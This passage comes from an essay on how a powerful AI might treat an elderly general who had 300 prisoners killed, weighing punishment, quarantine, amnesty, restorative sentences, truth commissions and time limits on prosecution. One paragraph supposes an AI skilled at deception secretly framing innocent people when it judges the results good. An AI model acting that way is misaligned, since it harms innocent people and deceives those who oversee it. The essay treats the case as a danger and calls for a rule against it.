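People on internet forums have made this argument directly to AI. *The Ethical Basilisk Thought Experiment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its name from Roko's basilisk, but the AI it describes punishes people for unethical conduct in general. Its author expects an ethical AI to hold people to account in proportion to their responsibilities, whatever they believed or intended. If medicine learns to extend life indefinitely, they expect thousands of rich investors to spend billions of years atoning for what they did.

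One reader asked why an ethical AI would inflict suffering that could not change the past and was not needed for deterrence. The reader saw punishment as a crude tool for beings of roughly equal power, and thought penalties had become milder through history as detection improved. The author answered that the purpose of ethics is to measure the value of what people do and respond to it, and that changing their behaviour is at most a by-product. On this view, an AI that could measure wrongs but chose not to respond would be unethical.

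The reader had the stronger argument. Even if an AI must respond to wrongs, the author gave no good reason for it to inflict suffering rather than make a public finding or order compensation. Most retributivists would also reject a system that ignored intentions, because they think guilt depends partly on a person's state of mind. But the reader also wrote that a powerful enough AI would not need to discipline people because it could control or even alter them. That alternative is disturbing too, since someone might reasonably prefer a year in prison to having a machine rewrite his character.

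A milder alternative comes from *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, a post about how anyone should respond to being wronged. It recommends searching for ways to repair the harm and prevent it from happening again, rather than ways to hurt the person responsible. Making that person pay for the repair also deters them as a side effect. A company that drops a rocket on your car can fully compensate you. If the rocket hits an irreplaceable work of art, the company should still pay what it can, although no sum will be enough.

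A commenter objected that some harm is beyond repair, and that some thieves are so rarely caught that repaying one theft would not deter them. If the police catch one theft in twenty, a thief who only has to return what he stole that time still profits from the other nineteen. Another reader suggested a compromise in which punishment is allowed only if the search finds nothing else that works. An AI that caught almost every thief would largely solve the problem of rare detection, but some harm would still be irreparable. The general's 300 victims are dead, though he could still say where the graves are. The philosopher Erin Kelly defends a similar approach in *Reparative Justice* (2018), arguing that wrongdoers should take over burdens that their victims now carry. She thinks this relies less than retribution does on proving exactly how blameworthy each person was.

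Another online debate was about how a future civilisation with almost unlimited resources should treat Hitler if it could bring him back to life. One participant argued that he should have as good a life as anyone, because he had not chosen the genes and surroundings that produced his brain, and hurting him would be pointless cruelty once he could harm nobody. Another thought that deliberately giving him a worse life might well be cruel, but that keeping him away from other people could be a reasonable way to protect them. His presence might also distress others even if he had reformed, and if resources were very large but limited, his victims would have a better claim to them.

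### Free will and quarantine

The argument about Hitler's brain is a version of free will scepticism, the view that nobody has the kind of control over their actions needed to deserve punishment. Caruso argues in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior* that what we do ultimately results from factors beyond our control. His argument does not depend on whether the laws of physics fix everything in advance. If a chance event in the general's brain tipped him towards giving the order, he had no more control over that event than he would have had over a chain of causes going back to his childhood. Some sceptics add that he could be fully responsible for his character only if he had created himself, which is impossible.

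Sceptics still need some way to deal with dangerous people. Pereboom compares them to carriers of a serious infectious disease. We may quarantine a carrier even though he is not to blame for catching it, because other people have a right to protect themselves. Pereboom thinks a society may detain a violent man on the same ground, without claiming that he deserves it.

The comparison limits what the society may do to him:

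- It may restrain him no more than his danger to others requires, and for minor offenders that may mean only some monitoring.
- It must try to rehabilitate him, just as doctors try to cure the people they quarantine.
- If he can never safely go free, it may not make his life any more miserable than safety requires.

Caruso adds that, as in public health, prevention should come first, by addressing causes of crime such as poverty, addiction and mental illness. He cites figures showing that about 20% of prison inmates have a serious mental illness. An AI that followed his model might therefore put more effort into clinics than into surveillance, which would restrict everyone else's freedom less.

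The quarantine model doesn't justify detaining the general for even a day, because he is no danger. A harder case is a twenty-year-old man who has never hurt anyone but who the AI predicts will probably kill. Disease carriers can be quarantined though they have done nothing wrong, so the same reasoning could justify restraining him to some degree. Caruso wants the least restrictive measure that works, and an AI able to intervene at the last moment would rarely need to lock the man up. Even so, the model might justify restraining him while leaving a mass murderer alone, and many people would think the murderer deserves the harsher treatment.

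Compatibilists, unlike the sceptics, hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes determined it. On their view, the general was responsible because he knew what he was ordering, could consider reasons against it, and wasn't forced to do it. A sleepwalker who killed someone would not have known what he was doing or been able to consider reasons against it. One participant in the Hitler debate similarly argued that choosing is a real step in the chain of causes, and that people partly shape their own brains by what they choose to think about. The reply was that genes and upbringing also explain why some people make that effort and others don't.

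The two sides disagree about whether being able to respond to reasons is enough to make a person deserve punishment, or whether the person must also be the original source of that ability. An AI could not settle this by learning more about the general, because both sides could agree on every fact about his brain and his past. But people who aren't sceptics can also oppose jailing him, because Bentham's argument applies equally if he acted freely.

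### Punishing the innocent

A well-known objection to Bentham is that his view could justify punishing innocent people. Suppose the police cannot find the man behind a series of murders, and others are starting to think they could get away with murder too. Framing an innocent man might save lives, so it seems that someone who cares only about results would have to approve.

Bentham thought his theory ruled out punishing people who could not have obeyed the law, such as the insane, because the threat of punishment has no effect on them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed that this does not follow. Threatening an insane man may be useless, but punishing him might still deter sane people who hope to avoid punishment by pretending to be insane.

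The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, last revised March 2026) sets out several replies. Some consequentialists accept that framing the man would be right if it had the best results. Others answer that in real life it almost never would, and that nobody could trust officials to recognise the exceptions, so officials should act as if it were always wrong. Critics respond that this still makes the man's safety depend on circumstances, even though he has a right not to be punished for something he did not do.

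A powerful AI that could stop the murders would gain nothing by framing anyone. But it might also be able to recognise the exceptional cases where framing someone would do more good than harm, and to keep the secret, which people doubt human officials can do. The greatest danger would come from an AI that was already very good at deception but could not yet prevent most crime. Its designers would be unwise to give it only the aim of producing good results, without a separate rule against punishing the innocent.

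One can argue for sparing the general without fully answering this objection, because a person can refuse ever to punish the innocent and still think it pointless to punish a guilty man when nobody benefits.

### Do the victims' wishes count?

Some of the relatives want to see the general in jail and might benefit if that happened. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's happiness, has to count theirs. Bentham considered such satisfaction a real good and thought courts should provide it where they could do so without causing extra harm. But he held that it could never justify a punishment by itself, because the pleasure is never as great as the offender's pain.

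That claim looks doubtful when there are many victims. Suppose that 1,500 relatives would each gain one unit of happiness from the general's imprisonment and that he would lose 1,000. Imprisoning him would then increase total happiness, even if it protected nobody. Total happiness would rise further if the AI broadcast his suffering to millions of strangers who enjoyed watching, so the view would support punishment as entertainment even though it starts from the premise that punishment is an evil.

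The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed excluding antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the sum of utility. He thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, so it cannot require us to help one person satisfy a wish to hurt another. An AI that followed his approach would ignore the pleasure of watching the general suffer, but it could still count a daughter's grief and her wish to know where her father is buried.

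Relatives who want prison may not all be malicious. The daughter may take no pleasure in the general's suffering and simply believe that justice requires it. If the AI counts her belief as a preference, desert re-enters the calculation, weighted by how many people believe in it. If the AI leaves her belief out, it dismisses her moral view without answering it. The AI would do better to treat what she says as an argument about what the general deserves and judge it on its merits. Bentham would have had little patience with her argument, since he mocked people who turn their feelings into rules of punishment and summed up their principle as "if you hate much, punish much".

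Satisfying the relatives can also have practical value, because some of them may try to kill the general themselves if the courts do nothing. This is a serious reason for a weak government to punish him, but an AI that could prevent other killings could prevent that killing too.

### Condemnation without deterrence

Punishment also expresses condemnation. A parking fine may only discourage people from parking badly, but a murder sentence publicly condemns the murder as a terrible wrong. That condemnation might still matter even if nobody needed deterring. If an AI made murder impossible and never spoke of old murders, people might come to see the rule against killing as an obstacle rather than something they have reason to respect. The relatives might also conclude that their society did not care much about the 300 dead.

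But a court could hear the relatives and convict the general in public without jailing him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics worry that harsh treatment hides the moral message more than it conveys it. A consequentialist could support a public trial without jail if it kept people's respect for life strong.

People may not believe that a court condemns a murder if the conviction carries no penalty. If burglars still went to prison while a general convicted of murder went home, many would conclude that the court thought burglary was worse. This is a reason for some penalty, but its force depends on what other offenders receive. In a society that had stopped imprisoning anyone, sending him home would not suggest that his crime was less serious.

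### Hart's mixed theory

Hart tried to keep what was right in Bentham's view without allowing the innocent to be punished. He separated the question of why a society should have a system of punishment from the questions of whom it may punish and how severely. His answer to the first was close to Bentham's. According to Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, Hart thought that the system is justified only if it reduces future wrongdoing, and that an offender's suffering is always bad, however guilty he is.

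Hart agreed with the retributivists that only offenders may be punished. He thought this rule matters for its own sake, not just as a means of reducing crime, and that it matters even when the offence was not morally wrong. Teaching notes from Pomona College explain his argument with one of his own examples, Nazi laws that forbade people to help the sick of some racial groups. Those laws were hideous, but punishing people who had not even broken them would have been a further injustice.

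Hart also thought a society should punish people only if they had a fair opportunity to obey the law. That is why courts excuse people who acted by accident or were insane. This lets people plan their lives knowing they will stay out of prison as long as they choose to follow the law. A society that values freedom has good reason to want that.

The general passes Hart's test for whom a state may punish, because he is guilty, was sane, and could have refused to give the order. He could complain of unfairness only if the law of the time really permitted the killings. But on Hart's view this shows only that the state may punish him, and any reason to do so depends on what punishment achieves.

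Hart might still support jailing the general, because he asked for the system of punishment to reduce wrongdoing, not for every sentence within it to do so. A country might need its murder law and apply it to all murderers, including old men who are now harmless. If an AI prevented only half of all murders, the country would still need that law, and the general could be jailed under it like anyone else. The legislature could make an exception for very old crimes or offenders, but it would have to consider whether exceptions weakened the law.

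If the AI prevented almost all serious crime, the system of punishment would lose its purpose, and Hart's theory would give no reason to keep prisons open just for the general. A court could still convict him to make the public record accurate, and order him to help find the graves.

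## The case for truth, repair and forgiveness

Hart's theory would let a court order the general to help find the graves, because the search does some good and burdens him little. Other philosophers think he owes the relatives this help whatever else it achieves, because a serious wrong leaves the wrongdoer with obligations to the people he harmed. The general had 300 prisoners killed and then kept silent for forty years. He cannot restore the lives, but he can give the relatives an admission of the killings, the location of the bodies and some of what he owns, none of which a prison sentence would provide.

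The philosopher Colleen Murphy examines what justice requires when a whole country has to deal with such wrongs. She argues that ordinary criminal justice assumes that crime is the exception and that most officials obey the law. After a dictatorship, neither is true. Officials committed many of the crimes, institutions keep some groups far below others, and nobody is sure who has authority or whether the new order will last. Murphy thinks justice should then aim to change how citizens and officials treat one another, so that people can rely on the law and have good reason to trust each other. In her view, a trial or truth commission has to help bring about that change and also be a fitting response to the particular victims and wrongdoers, so a government may not simply set aside the victims' claims for the sake of a more peaceful future.

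Her account fits the general's country in the first years after his regime fell. If its courts have worked well for decades since, an ordinary murder trial might be enough. But a powerful AI could bring back some of the conditions she describes, because people would again be unsure who had authority over them and whether to trust that authority.

### Forgiveness, pardon, amnesty and forgetting

Forgiveness, amnesty, pardon and forgetting would leave the general in different positions. If the daughter of a dead prisoner forgives him, a prosecutor can still charge him. An amnesty would prevent the prosecution, but the daughter might still resent him. A pardon normally follows a conviction. The president cancels some or all of his sentence, but the finding that he murdered 300 people stands. If the AI sealed the archives and everyone forgot the killings, nobody would have forgiven him, because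 nobody would know there was anything to forgive.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt valued forgiveness because people cannot undo what they have done. As Fenwick and colleagues explain her argument, a person whom nobody ever forgave would remain tied to a single deed for life. Revenge does not help, because one act of revenge provokes another and everyone keeps reacting to the original wrong. Forgiveness is not just another reaction to the wrong, so it allows something new to begin. Arendt thought punishment could also bring a wrong to an end, so she saw it as an alternative to forgiveness, not its opposite. But she believed that some offences are beyond both. The murder of 300 prisoners may well be one of them, so it is unclear whether she would have wanted anyone to forgive the general.

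G. W. F. Hegel was more interested in the person who judges. In a scene from his *Phenomenology of Spirit*, someone confesses a wrong and hopes that the listener will admit to being fallible too. The listener refuses and stands apart as a pure observer. Hegel calls this judge the "hard heart" and considers him a hypocrite, since judging is also an act and is done from a limited point of view. Forgiveness comes when the judge gives up the claim to purity and stops treating the deed as the whole truth about the person.

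This describes many quarrels well, but it fits the general's case poorly. A woman whose father he killed has nothing to confess to him, and he has not confessed anything to her. Hegel's warning applies better to a public, or an AI, that would only ever see the general as a murderer, whatever he did next.

### Amnesty for truth in South Africa

South Africa's last white government and the African National Congress negotiated the end of apartheid while the old security forces still had their weapons. The interim constitution of 1993 promised an amnesty, and a law of 1995 set the terms. A committee of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission then dealt with people one at a time:

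1. Each person had to apply individually and list the acts for which he wanted amnesty.
2. He had to show that each act had a political objective and took place between March 1960 and May 1994.
3. He had to disclose everything relevant that he knew. For killings, torture and other grave abuses he did so at a public hearing, where victims could question him and oppose his application.
4. If the committee granted amnesty, nobody could prosecute him or sue him for those acts. He did not have to apologise.
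5. If the committee refused, or if he never applied, prosecutors could still charge him.

About 7,100 people applied for amnesty. The commission's 2000 tally showed 849 grants and 5,392 refusals, but later counts put the grants at nearly 1,200. Most of those refused were prisoners whose crimes the committee considered ordinary rather than political.

The hearings brought out facts that the police had hidden for years, sometimes causing the victims great distress. Tony Yengeni, an activist, asked Jeffrey Benzien, the policeman who had tortured him, to demonstrate how he suffocated people with a wet bag. Benzien, who later received amnesty, did so and then reminded Yengeni in public how quickly he had given up a comrade.

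People had a reason to confess only if they feared prosecution. In 1996 a court convicted Eugene de Kock, who had led a police death squad, and many police officers applied for amnesty. Later that year another court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, and few senior soldiers came forward. When the commission finished, it gave prosecutors about 300 cases, but they took very few to court. In 1999 the committee refused amnesty to the policemen involved in the death of the activist Steve Biko, but the state never put them on trial. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into whether officials had blocked such prosecutions.

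The government was also slow to repair the harm. The commission had recommended payments of roughly 20,000 rand a year for six years to each victim it recognised. In 2003 the government decided on a single payment of 30,000 rand, about a quarter of that total. Victims lost the right to sue as soon as the committee granted an amnesty, but they waited years for this payment. Support for the amnesty later fell among victims in Cape Town, according to a survey that Peters and Esala (2026) describe in *Accountability for Atrocities*.

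South Africa's record is therefore weak evidence against exchanging amnesty for truth, because the state never fully carried out its side of the exchange. An AI that controlled enforcement could have prosecuted everyone who stayed silent. It might not have needed to offer amnesty at all, since the negotiators of 1993 promised it to people who were armed.

### Colombia's restorative sentences

Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas created a court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, that still penalises those who confess but keeps them out of prison. Defendants who admit responsibility, tell the truth and make amends to their victims receive five to eight years of restricted liberty. Those who deny the charges and lose at trial can go to prison for up to 20 years. Under these rules, the general could live at home and spend his working days searching for the graves, but only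 if he confessed.

The court passed its first sentences in September 2025, giving the seven FARC leaders eight years each for the kidnappings. Two days later it sentenced 12 former soldiers to five and a half to eight years for 135 killings of civilians, whom the army had passed off as rebels killed in combat. JusticeInfo's *Colombia: Two historical judgements and the questions they leave* (2025) describes the work the court chose for the FARC leaders, which included searching for missing people, teaching villagers about landmines and laying memorial tiles for kidnapping victims. The leaders could deduct one day for every two they had already spent on such work. But the judges did not define the area in which they had to stay, so it was hard to tell how much liberty they would lose. The court also let two of the seven keep their seats in the senate. Ingrid Betancourt, a politician whom the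 FARC had held hostage for six years, was among the victims who said they would challenge the sentence before international bodies, Agence France-Presse reported.

The sentences became final in July 2026. In the interview *Complying with JEP Rulings Is an Obligation of the Colombian State* (ICTJ, 2026), María Camila Moreno, who heads ICTJ's Colombian office, explains that the appeal judges upheld the convictions but dropped some charges, including slavery and torture, because the court had added them too late. The judges also added specific projects, timetables and ways of checking compliance, some of which victims had proposed.

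The FARC leaders' sentences formally began in September 2026. Their terms are between five and eight years after deductions, according to Rodriguez Cuero (2026) in *JEP pone en marcha las sanciones contra el antiguo Secretariado*. The plan has 79 activities in 12 of Colombia's departments, and the men work from eight to five on weekdays. They wear or carry electronic monitors, live at an approved address and need permission to leave their department.

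It is too early to know how much the work will repair. Colombia's comptroller general has estimated that the first sentences could cost up to 500 billion pesos, and the president elected in 2026, Abelardo de la Espriella, campaigned against the court. Semana's *JEP formalizó sanción contra excomandantes de las Farc por secuestro* (2026) reports that a cut to the court's budget was still pending when the sentences began. Even a well-designed sentence of this kind depends on several governments in a row paying for it. A powerful AI could probably find the money and supervise the work, so Colombia's basic idea applies to such an AI more than these difficulties do.

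### What happened in Sierra Leone

Supporters of truth commissions often say that talking about past violence heals people as well as societies. Researchers tested this in Sierra Leone, where a civil war from 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 people and neighbours committed many of the atrocities against each other. A local organisation, Fambul Tok ("Family Talk"), trained village committees in mediation and then held two-day bonfire ceremonies where victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators confessed and asked for forgiveness. No one went to prison or received money.

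Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016), in *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being*, studied 2,383 people in 200 villages. They sorted 100 clusters of villages into similar pairs and randomly chose one cluster from each pair to hold the ceremonies. The other clusters held none, so later differences between the two groups were very probably due to the programme.

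The programme made people more forgiving. The researchers asked people the war had hurt how they felt about the person responsible, for example whether they spent time thinking about revenge. At the start, people who had lost a family member were less forgiving than people who had suffered in other ways. The programme's effect was about 30% as large as that gap, according to an earlier version of the study, *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?* (2015). Friendship and support networks were about 11% stronger, and people gave more to schools and other shared projects. They did not become more likely to excuse the fighters, so they were forgiving them without excusing what they had done.

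But the programme also made people's mental health worse. About 11% of people in villages that held the ceremonies showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), against about 8% in the comparison villages. Depression also rose, by 47% of the effect associated with having been maimed in the war, and anxiety rose by 37% of that effect. J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, a summary by a network that promotes such trials, instead presents those two figures as increases in how common the conditions were, which would be a more alarming result.

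The researchers returned to 40 clusters after nine months and again after 31, and neither the forgiveness nor the psychological harm had faded. Only about 40% of people surveyed in the programme villages had attended a ceremony, so the harm may have reached some who stayed away. If so, an AI could not fully protect the relatives who want to be left in peace just by letting them skip the hearing.

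The study compared truth-telling with doing nothing, so it did not show whether a trial and a prison sentence would have been easier or harder on the victims. The gains may also be smaller in the general's case, because the relatives may never meet the general, whereas Sierra Leone's villagers had to go on living beside the people who had attacked them. The relatives would have fewer broken ties to mend, but their memories would be just as painful.

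Other research is weaker but mostly agrees. *The impacts of peace and conflict resolution interventions on mental health* (García Durán, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies and rated only the Sierra Leone trial as having a low risk of bias. It found that truth-telling was often associated with more distress among survivors. In one study of Rwanda's gacaca courts, where communities tried people accused of taking part in the 1994 genocide, survivors who testified averaged 45.5 on a scale of PTSD symptoms, compared with 33.7 for those who attended without testifying. Those who testified may have suffered more to begin with. But if speaking in public causes the harm, an AI could spare many relatives by proving the facts from documents and remains.

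Finding the dead may also help more than hearings do. Peters and Esala reviewed 103 studies of individuals and communities for the Center for Victims of Torture and found limited but encouraging evidence that exhumations help. In Zimbabwe, people widely saw the reburial of bodies from mass graves as putting wrongs right.

### Does revenge make people feel better?

Relatives who would find a truth hearing painful might expect more relief from seeing the general in jail. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert tested a mild version of this expectation in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008). Students played an investment game for small sums with three other players, whom they believed were people but a computer controlled. One of these players urged everyone to cooperate, then kept her own money while sharing in the profits from theirs. Of the 15 students who were given the chance to pay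 to fine her, 14 did.

The students who could fine her were in a worse mood afterward than those who could not, averaging 3.52 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.79. They were also thinking about her more ten minutes later. Yet every one of them believed they would have felt worse without the chance to punish her.

A later experiment with 75 students compared punishing a cheat with watching someone else do it. Students who could fine the cheat themselves averaged 3.74. Those who saw another player do it averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different from the 4.58 of students who saw no punishment. If an AI or a court jailed the general, the relatives would be watching, so the closest comparison is between the last two groups. It suggests that the relatives would feel neither much better nor much worse.

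That comparison is distant, because losing a dollar or two to a stranger is nothing like losing a father, and the researchers followed the students for only ten minutes. In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance* also argues that revenge may reduce aggressive thoughts even when it leaves people feeling worse. The experiments give reason to doubt confident promises that punishment will bring the relatives peace. They don't affect Moore's argument, because he never thought the purpose of punishment was to make victims feel better.

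### The right to remain unfinished

An AI that keeps a perfect record makes it harder to leave a wrong in the past. Fenwick and colleagues draw one danger from Hegel, that people may treat an old deed as proof of what someone is, and another from Arendt, that the deed may keep determining what happens to that person. A predictive system can combine the two. If it labels a man high-risk because of an old conviction, the label brings closer supervision, which produces new records that seem to confirm the label.

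They propose a "right to remain unfinished", which means that no record or computer profile may have the final word on who a person is or could become. Four more specific rights support it:

- **Limits on the weight of older records.** A conviction should normally count for less as the years pass, and an institution that still relies on it should have to explain why. Fifteen years without another offence should make a difference.
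- **Re-evaluation.** A person may accept that a record is true and still ask whether it is fair to judge him by it now. He is entitled to a fresh look, though not to a favourable result.
- **Reassessment of inferences.** A conviction is a fact, but "dangerous" is a conclusion that someone drew from it. Such conclusions should expire unless somebody checks them again, and an old risk score should not automatically feed into a new one.
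- **Time limits on use.** The state may keep a record in its archives for historians and victims while the law forbids its use in certain decisions.

The last of these removes much of the apparent conflict between truth and forgiveness. An AI could preserve everything about the 300 killings and still stop a housing office from using the file. But the rights bind only institutions, so a neighbour who has read about a murder will still remember it after an agency's deadline has passed.

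The authors give no formula for how fast a record should lose weight, and they expect the rate to vary with the offence. If a record lost half its weight every ten years, a forty-year-old conviction would count for one-sixteenth as much as a new one. For the general, the date when his record starts to lose weight matters more. If that were the day of the killings, he would gain forty years of credit for hiding them. It seems fairer to start when he admits what he did or when a court convicts him.

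### Objections on behalf of the victims

The people with the best claim to forgive the general are dead. Their children can forgive him for wronging them by taking away a parent, but not for what he did to the parent. A defender of forgiveness can accept this and ask for less. Fenwick and colleagues point out that a state can stop imposing burdens without feeling forgiveness, and they cite the legal scholar Martha Minow, who counts pardons and even bankruptcy among the legal ways of letting go of justified claims. An AI or a government could therefore end the general's punishment, as long as it did not announce that he had been forgiven.

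Pressure to forgive can wrong a victim again. Jean Améry, who survived Auschwitz, defended his resentment and thought it immoral to forgive merely because society wanted to move on. Applying Hegel's phrase "hard heart" to victims' relatives makes this worse, since a daughter does not deserve blame for refusing to forgive her father's killer. A powerful AI would increase the danger. If it ran the hospitals and paid the pensions, even a gentle suggestion that she meet the general could feel like an order. She should be able to refuse privately, and her compensation should not depend on her answer.

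A retributivist will add that telling the truth is too easy if no penalty follows, since the general could confess and go home the next day. Truth without repair can also anger victims. Peters and Esala cite research in which some survivors in Sierra Leone called the official truth commission, which was separate from the village ceremonies, a "provocation" because it offered them nothing material. Colombia's sentences partly answer both complaints, since the wrongdoer loses some of his freedom and spends years on work meant to repair the harm. At 80, the general could perhaps do little digging, but he could give up his pension and medals and spend his days going through maps with investigators. A retributivist may still think this far too light for 300 murders. Defenders of repair have to reply either that he deserves no more than this, or that the relatives' needs matter more than what he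 deserves.

### What an AI could and could not do

South Africa's amnesty committee had to decide whether each applicant had told the whole truth, often with little evidence to check his story against. An AI could compare a general's account with all the surviving orders, photographs and human remains. It could also hear his account before revealing its evidence, which would show whether he was being honest or admitting only what it could already prove.

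However, the more the AI knows, the less reason it has to bargain. South Africa gave up prosecutions to get information, but the AI has already proved the killings. The general can still offer to reveal where the missing graves are. If the AI found them itself, for example by searching satellite images for disturbed ground and matching DNA to living relatives, he would have no information left to trade. The only reason for leniency would then be mercy, or the value to the relatives of hearing him admit the killings.

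Money raises a similar problem, because a payment from the AI would not be amends from the wrongdoer. An AI that made a society rich could pay every family generously, and the families would welcome the money. But if a stranger repays what a thief stole, the thief has still done nothing to make up for the theft. The AI could pay for the funerals and for counselling, which Cilliers and colleagues recommend adding to ceremonies like those in Sierra Leone, but it could not apologise on the general's behalf. If it made him read out an apology, the relatives would know that the AI had written it.

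## The case for leaving old wrongs alone

Some people would rather the AI didn't reopen the general's case through trials, truth hearings or searches for graves, even if they think he is guilty. They may believe that too much time has passed, that his act was lawful when he did it, that later changes have ended the old claims, or that the country is better off not talking about the killings. Some of these reasons apply much better to stolen land than to murder.

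### Time limits on prosecution

A statute of limitations bars prosecution after a set period from the date of the crime. Most countries have such laws, according to Kitai-Sangero (2013), and the period is usually longer for graver offences. The default for US federal crimes is five years. The Swiss limit for murder is 30 years, which the legal scholar Christopher Geth discusses in Dieffenbacher's interview *No statute of limitations on serious crimes*.

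The usual justification for time limits on prosecution is that evidence decays. The US Supreme Court, quoted in NACDL's *Statutes of Limitations Are an Essential Safeguard*, wanted to protect people from having to answer charges after time had obscured the basic facts. It added that a deadline encourages the police to investigate promptly. Offenders also change, and people build their lives on the expectation that old matters are closed. A woman who stole a coat at 19 may have a career and three children by the time she is 50. Gless and Meyer describe the traditional aim of the Swiss limits as forgiving and forgetting, but point out that a change in the offender does not undo the harm.

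Many countries set no time limit for prosecuting the gravest crimes. Walter Rauff, who helped devise systems of mass murder that killed roughly 97,000 people, escaped trial because the time limit for murder had expired before Chilean authorities arrested him. Robinson and Robinson contrast him with Oskar Gröning, whom a German court convicted as an accessory to murder nearly 70 years after the war. By then Germany had abolished its time limit for murder, largely so that its courts could still try Nazi killers.

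Besides the scale of the crimes, a good reason for the exemption is that a time limit assumes somebody could have prosecuted earlier. When the killers run the state, no prosecutor dares to bring a case. If the general's allies controlled the courts for much of those forty years, a time limit would reward him for having had powerful friends.

### AI and old evidence

Investigators already use AI on archives too large for people to read. The UN body that investigates crimes in Syria has hundreds of thousands of Arabic documents, many of them poor images. Teo describes how its software groups them by official stamps, letterheads and signatures, which helps investigators work out who gave orders to whom. The International Criminal Court is adding automatic translation, transcription and face recognition to its evidence system. The ICRC's *Memorializing IHL violations in the age of AI* (2026)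 suggests AI could also cross-check records scattered across several archives, work that is slow and distressing for people.

These methods depend on surviving records. The UN's investigators for Myanmar have gathered more than 28 million items, but Human Rights Myanmar's *The effect of digital repression on transitional justice in Myanmar* describes how the military destroys digital records and treats documenting abuses as a crime. The identification of Jakobus Onnen in the 1941 photograph also relied less on software than the 99% match suggests. According to DW's *Holocaust photo* (2025), an Austrian soldier's diary supplied the place and date. Onnen's sister had destroyed his letters, but a retired teacher recognised his wife's uncle and sent family pictures, without which the software would have had no photograph of Onnen to match.

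AI also makes mistakes and helps people fake evidence. Teo warns that face recognition can wrongly identify a missing person and give a family false hope, and that fabricated images can encourage denial of real atrocities. Someone an AI accuses of a forty-year-old crime would need a real chance to challenge the match.

Better recovery of evidence weakens the argument from decayed evidence but does not remove it. FindLaw made the same point about DNA, which can identify a rapist long after a victim's memory of his face becomes unreliable. But DNA cannot show whether a woman consented, so a man who admits having sex with her may still need witnesses who have since died. Similarly, an AI could recover a written order to shoot prisoners but find no trace of the threat that made a lieutenant carry it out. Before reopening a case, it would have to check whether evidence for the defence had survived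 to the same extent as evidence for the prosecution.

Of the other reasons for time limits, two would weaken and one would grow stronger. An AI would not need a deadline to investigate promptly. It could also check whether a particular offender had changed, whereas a time limit assumes that most people do. But people's expectation that old matters are closed would need more protection than it does now. Today, people escape prosecution for most of the minor offences of their youth because those offences are forgotten. An AI that found evidence of every stolen coat and false tax return could prosecute a large part of the adult population. Time limits for ordinary crimes would then become more important, as would the limits on old records that are part of the right to remain unfinished.

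None of this helps the general much. The proof against him is complete, and he could not fairly expect that nobody would ever find it. His best argument would be that a time limit had already expired. In the United States, a legislature can extend a limit that is still running but cannot revive one that has run out. *The Epstein Indictment and Statutes of Limitations* (Dorf on Law, 2019) explains that Congress abolished the limit for child sex trafficking in 2006, but only for later crimes and for earlier ones that prosecutors could still charge then. If the general's country had a 30-year limit for murder with no exemption, the limit would have expired ten years before the AI found its proof, and prosecuting him would mean changing the rules after the fact.

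### Acts that were lawful at the time

Most legal systems forbid courts from punishing someone for an act that was lawful at the time. People can obey only rules that exist, and a government that could invent crimes afterwards could jail anyone it disliked. But the rule can also protect people who committed atrocities that their government had made lawful.

In 1944 a German woman who was having an affair wanted to get rid of her husband, a soldier home on leave, so she reported him for insulting Hitler. A court-martial sentenced him to death, although the army seems to have sent him to the front instead. After the war, prosecutors charged her under an 1871 code with illegally depriving him of his liberty. She argued that Nazi statutes had made his remarks a crime. *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited* (Dyzenhaus 2008) reconstructs the case and the famous debate that followed.

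In 1946, the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch had proposed what lawyers call Radbruch's formula, a test for such statutes. Under it, judges should normally apply even an unjust statute, because people need to be able to rely on the law. But a statute loses its legal force when its injustice becomes intolerable.

H. L. A. Hart thought the formula hid a moral choice. In his view the Nazi statutes had been law, however evil. He thought Germans should either leave the woman alone or pass an openly retroactive law to punish her, admitting that they were sacrificing an important principle because letting her go seemed worse.

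The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that Hart gave the Nazi courts too much credit. The statutes did not compel a conviction, since they covered public remarks and the husband had been talking to his wife. Fuller believed that law has minimum standards of its own, such as judges applying statutes as written, and that the Nazi system had fallen far below them. He also feared that people would take revenge themselves while the courts waited for parliament to act.

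Hart had also misunderstood what the judges did. H. O. Pappe showed that the appeal court in Bamberg never declared the Nazi statutes invalid. It convicted the woman because she had no duty to report her husband and had used the court-martial as her instrument, and it treated the court-martial's judges as blameless. Dyzenhaus finds this reasoning contrived and prefers a 1952 decision by West Germany's Federal Court of Justice in a similar case. That court held that the court-martial had itself broken German law by stretching the word "public" to cover a private conversation and by imposing a grossly excessive sentence. The informer had therefore helped to commit a crime under the law of the time. Dyzenhaus sides with Fuller. *Radbruch and Hart on the Grudge Informer* (2002) also criticises Hart for neglecting Radbruch's main concern, the position of judges who have to deal with such statutes.

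The 1952 approach would suit an AI with good archives, because it requires the fewest new moral judgments. If an emergency decree let the general execute prisoners after a trial, and the AI finds that he held no trials, then he broke his own dictatorship's law, and nobody has to decide whether the decree was too evil to count as law.

German courts faced the problem again after reunification in 1990, when they tried East German guards who had shot people trying to escape. Most of the guards based their defence on East German law, in particular by arguing that they had obeyed orders, as Moens explains in *The German Border Guard Cases*. In 1992, the Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of two guards who had killed a 20-year-old man as he climbed a ladder at the Berlin Wall in 1984. The court drew on Radbruch's formula to hold that no law could justify killing unarmed people merely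 to stop them leaving. It also held that East German judges could have read their own law, together with a human-rights treaty the state had ratified, as forbidding the shots.

Both guards received suspended sentences, which reflected their youth and low rank. Several leaders responsible for the border went to prison. The Constitutional Court accepted in 1996 that the ban on retroactive punishment need not apply in cases of extreme injustice. The European Court of Human Rights upheld leaders' convictions in 2001 on the narrower ground that the killings had already been crimes under East German and international law.

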